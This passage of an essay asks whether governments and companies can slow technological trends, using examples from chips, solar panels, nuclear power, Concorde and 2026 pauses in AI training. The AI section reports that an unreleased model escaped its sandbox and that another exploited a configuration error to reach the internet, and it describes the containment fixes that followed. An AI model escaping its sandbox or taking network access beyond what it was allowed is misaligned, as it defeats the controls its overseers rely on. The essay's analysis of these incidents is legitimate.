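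Nordhaus's data on computing suggest that the roadmap had only a modest effect. The decade of fastest improvement, 1985–95, was mostly over before the first roadmap appeared, and the fast trend began long before anyone published a target.

Kurzweil had a point when he rejected the suggestion by IBM's Randy Isaac that Moore's law might be only "a set of industry expectations and goals", because expectations can't explain a trend that began before they did. But they may explain why the trend stayed so regular, since the industry's roadmap was meant to bring every supplier to the same stage at the same time. Successful coordination would produce a smooth curve, so the smoothness isn't evidence that nobody was steering the process.

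### Subsidies and the price of solar panels

Solar panels are a clearer example of how governments can drive down costs. In the 1950s and 1960s the main buyers were space programmes, which needed light power supplies and could afford almost any price. Japan began subsidising panels on house roofs in 1994. From 2000, Germany made grid companies buy solar electricity at a high price fixed for twenty years. Chinese manufacturers then built huge factories to meet this demand, often with cheap credit and land from local governments.

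The cost of solar panels fell by about 97% between 1980 and 2012. In 2018 Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik estimated how much each cause contributed. They attributed about 60% of the fall to policies that enlarged the market, which gave companies reasons to do research and build bigger factories, and much of the rest to publicly funded research. These shares depend on their model, because a company that builds a larger factory usually improves its methods at the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

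Wright's law would predict the same fall in cost whoever buys the panels, but governments changed how quickly cumulative production grew. Until the 2010s, unsubsidized solar electricity cost too much for most buyers, so lower prices alone would have brought in few new customers.

The policies affected the curve, but their effects are easy to miss on a forty-year graph. Solar panel prices stopped falling for several years in the mid-2000s, when subsidised demand outran the supply of purified silicon, then dropped steeply once new silicon plants opened. When Spain capped its subsidies in 2008, its market collapsed within a year, but world sales kept growing because other countries were still paying subsidies. One government could cut back without visibly changing the world trend, though it doesn't follow that all of them could have.

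E/acc supporters might reply, plausibly, that the market would have developed solar power eventually, since panels already had buyers in remote places without a power grid. But that could have taken decades, and the claim of an accelerating loop is about speed.

### Nuclear power and supersonic flight

American electricity companies ordered reactors in large numbers until 1973, but later cancelled every one they ordered in the rest of the decade. Growth in electricity demand slowed sharply after the 1973 oil shock, interest rates were high and reactors were getting more expensive. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 can't have caused the decline, because new orders had already dried up.

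Regulation explains part of the rising cost of building nuclear plants. In 2020 Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from soft costs such as engineering and supervision. New safety rules added to that work, especially when they forced builders to redesign a plant halfway through construction. Badly organised building sites added to it too, and researchers can't cleanly separate the two effects.

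The role of political choice in nuclear power is easier to see in other countries. France's government decided in 1974 to build reactors as fast as it could, and within about fifteen years they supplied roughly three-quarters of the country's electricity. Austria finished a reactor at Zwentendorf and then voted in 1978, by 50.5% to 49.5%, not to switch it on. Germany closed its last three working reactors in 2023. The Austrian and German reactors were already built, so construction costs can't explain these decisions.

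These countries stopped a technology without stopping economic growth, because they could burn coal and gas or import power instead. Defenders of the techno-capital loop can fairly say that capital moved elsewhere, but they then have to accept that people can stop a particular technology. Which technology gets used matters a good deal to anyone who lives near a coal plant or a reactor.

The top speed of passenger flight rose for decades and then fell. Airliners flew at about 100 miles an hour in the late 1920s, and Concorde flew at about 1,350 from 1976. If top speed had kept growing at that rate for another fifty years, airliners would now fly at about 18,000 miles an hour, roughly the speed of a satellite in low orbit. Instead, British Airways and Air France retired Concorde in 2003, and passengers went back to flying at under 600.

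Cost was probably the main reason Concorde sold so poorly. It burned far more fuel per passenger than an ordinary jet, and only the state-owned airlines of the two countries that had paid for its development ever bought it. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options in January 1973, a few months before the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the noise. Regulators had proposed the ban in 1970, so the airlines may have expected it. But the ban left the Atlantic route open, and no other airline wanted the plane even for that route.

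Congress stopped funding the American rival, Boeing's supersonic airliner, in 1971, after campaigns about its cost and its effects on the environment. Governments had started both projects and could end them, so the cancellation is weak evidence against a loop that runs on profit. Supersonic flight never earned enough to fund a next generation of aircraft.

### AI companies that stopped their own training

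OpenAI paused training twice in 2026. In August an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed environment for running AI systems that a company doesn't fully trust. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company then paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. According to OpenAI, the pause covered reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. It lasted two weeks, but the largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

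In September another research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company had teams of AI agents look for ways out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October, without internet access.

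Anthropic's pause did not follow an incident. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had agreed. Amodei published a second part on 30 November. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend.

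The delay is hard to verify. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when pretraining starts. A reader of StanislavKrym's LessWrong forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and moved on to the next stage. But Anthropic had told investors in its October listing documents that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month. As Tech Trenches accepts, a false statement there would carry legal risk, so Anthropic probably did postpone something.

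The delay was also partial. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller research projects continued, which by Amodei's account would make up for some of the lost time. But dozens of engineers moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were following them. Moving staff is a more convincing sign of a slowdown than a changed date, because those people would otherwise have worked on the next model.

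### Whether the pauses slowed anything

None of these pauses is visible in the measured trends, and they were too short to be expected to show up. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by about 16 points a year, so a six-week delay amounts to less than 2 points of growth. The best score rises in jumps, when a company releases a better model, and a gap that small would be hard to distinguish from the usual unevenness. Any effect of Anthropic's delay would also appear only when the postponed model comes out, months from now.

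METR's time horizons would be more sensitive. With a doubling every four months, a six-week delay would shorten the horizon on a given date by about a fifth. But METR no longer trusts its measurements of the strongest models, so this measure can't detect the effect either.

OpenAI has published another measure, perplexity, on which progress sped up in the year of the company's pauses. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes that developers use it to compare their models and agree on safety limits. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives the logarithm of the score as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that answered long-standing mathematical questions. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity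 As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing almost no gain between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later, and then a very large gain in 2026.

This is weak evidence that pausing has no effect, because perplexity measures pretraining and the August pause was in reinforcement learning. The graph would not show the pause's effect, however large. The shape of the graph is also uncertain. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI trends, suspects a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that it had little unseen text to test on. Pachocki credits the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to AI doing the research. If he is right, the acceleration came mainly from funding decisions people made years earlier.

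Some AI companies carried on while their rivals paused. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is hostile to Amodei's proposals, counts four Gemini 4 models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November. OpenAI went back to expanding access, and on 2 December it agreed to supply its GPT-6 models to a SpaceX-owned coding tool, according to bdnews24's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Anthropic released two new models on 9 November, during its own delay. These models had finished pretraining earlier, so the releases don't contradict the delay, but customers would hardly have noticed a pause.

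*Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports that OpenAI said its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it couldn't tell whether rivals followed similar standards. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

### A company's brake and an industry's

Amodei calls a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable", which combines a claim about what people can do with a claim about what they should do. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asks him to separate the two by saying whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant developer joined it. If he would, competition is stopping him from pausing. If he wouldn't, Anthropic is continuing by choice rather than because the loop forces it to.

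Roger Dearnaley, a LessWrong commenter, explains how a company could believe advanced AI is dangerous and still not stop building it. Suppose its leaders think there is an 80% chance that things go well if they build it themselves, and a 60% chance if a rival does. By their own estimate, stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely. If every company reasoned this way, they would all continue, although each would prefer that everyone slowed down. This is the most defensible version of the claim that nobody can stop the process. It depends on each company trusting itself more than its rivals, and on the lack of an enforceable agreement between them.

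Anthropic has adopted a rule that, after it finishes training any new model that advances the frontier, it must wait 14 days before using that model for research on more capable ones, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to pass an enforceable law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. He compares this wait to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor.

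Such a wait would rule out a singularity, which requires the time each turn of the loop takes to shrink towards zero. If every model had to wait 90 days before helping to build the next, the loop could turn at most about four times a year, however capable the models became. Growth could still accelerate within that limit. Anthropic's 14-day rule allows up to 26 turns a year, so it hardly restricts companies that now take months to build each generation.

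In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each capability threshold. UA.News points out that the statement doesn't explain what would happen to a company that broke the limits.

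Both proposals have critics who distrust whoever would have the power to slow AI. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would regulate it. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to get rules that would protect it from competitors. The two critics assume the rules would work, and so accept that a government could slow the industry.

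OpenAI stopped its own training within days of the September incident, while Congress has yet to pass a limit on self-improving AI, so Land's idea that societies decide too slowly fits governments better than companies. A pause at one company shows that its managers can stop its training, but it does not steer the industry if other companies keep going. A better test would be a pause that all the leading developers joined, that outsiders could check, and that lasted long enough to change a measured trend. American orders for nuclear reactors stopped that completely in the 1970s, though nobody planned it.
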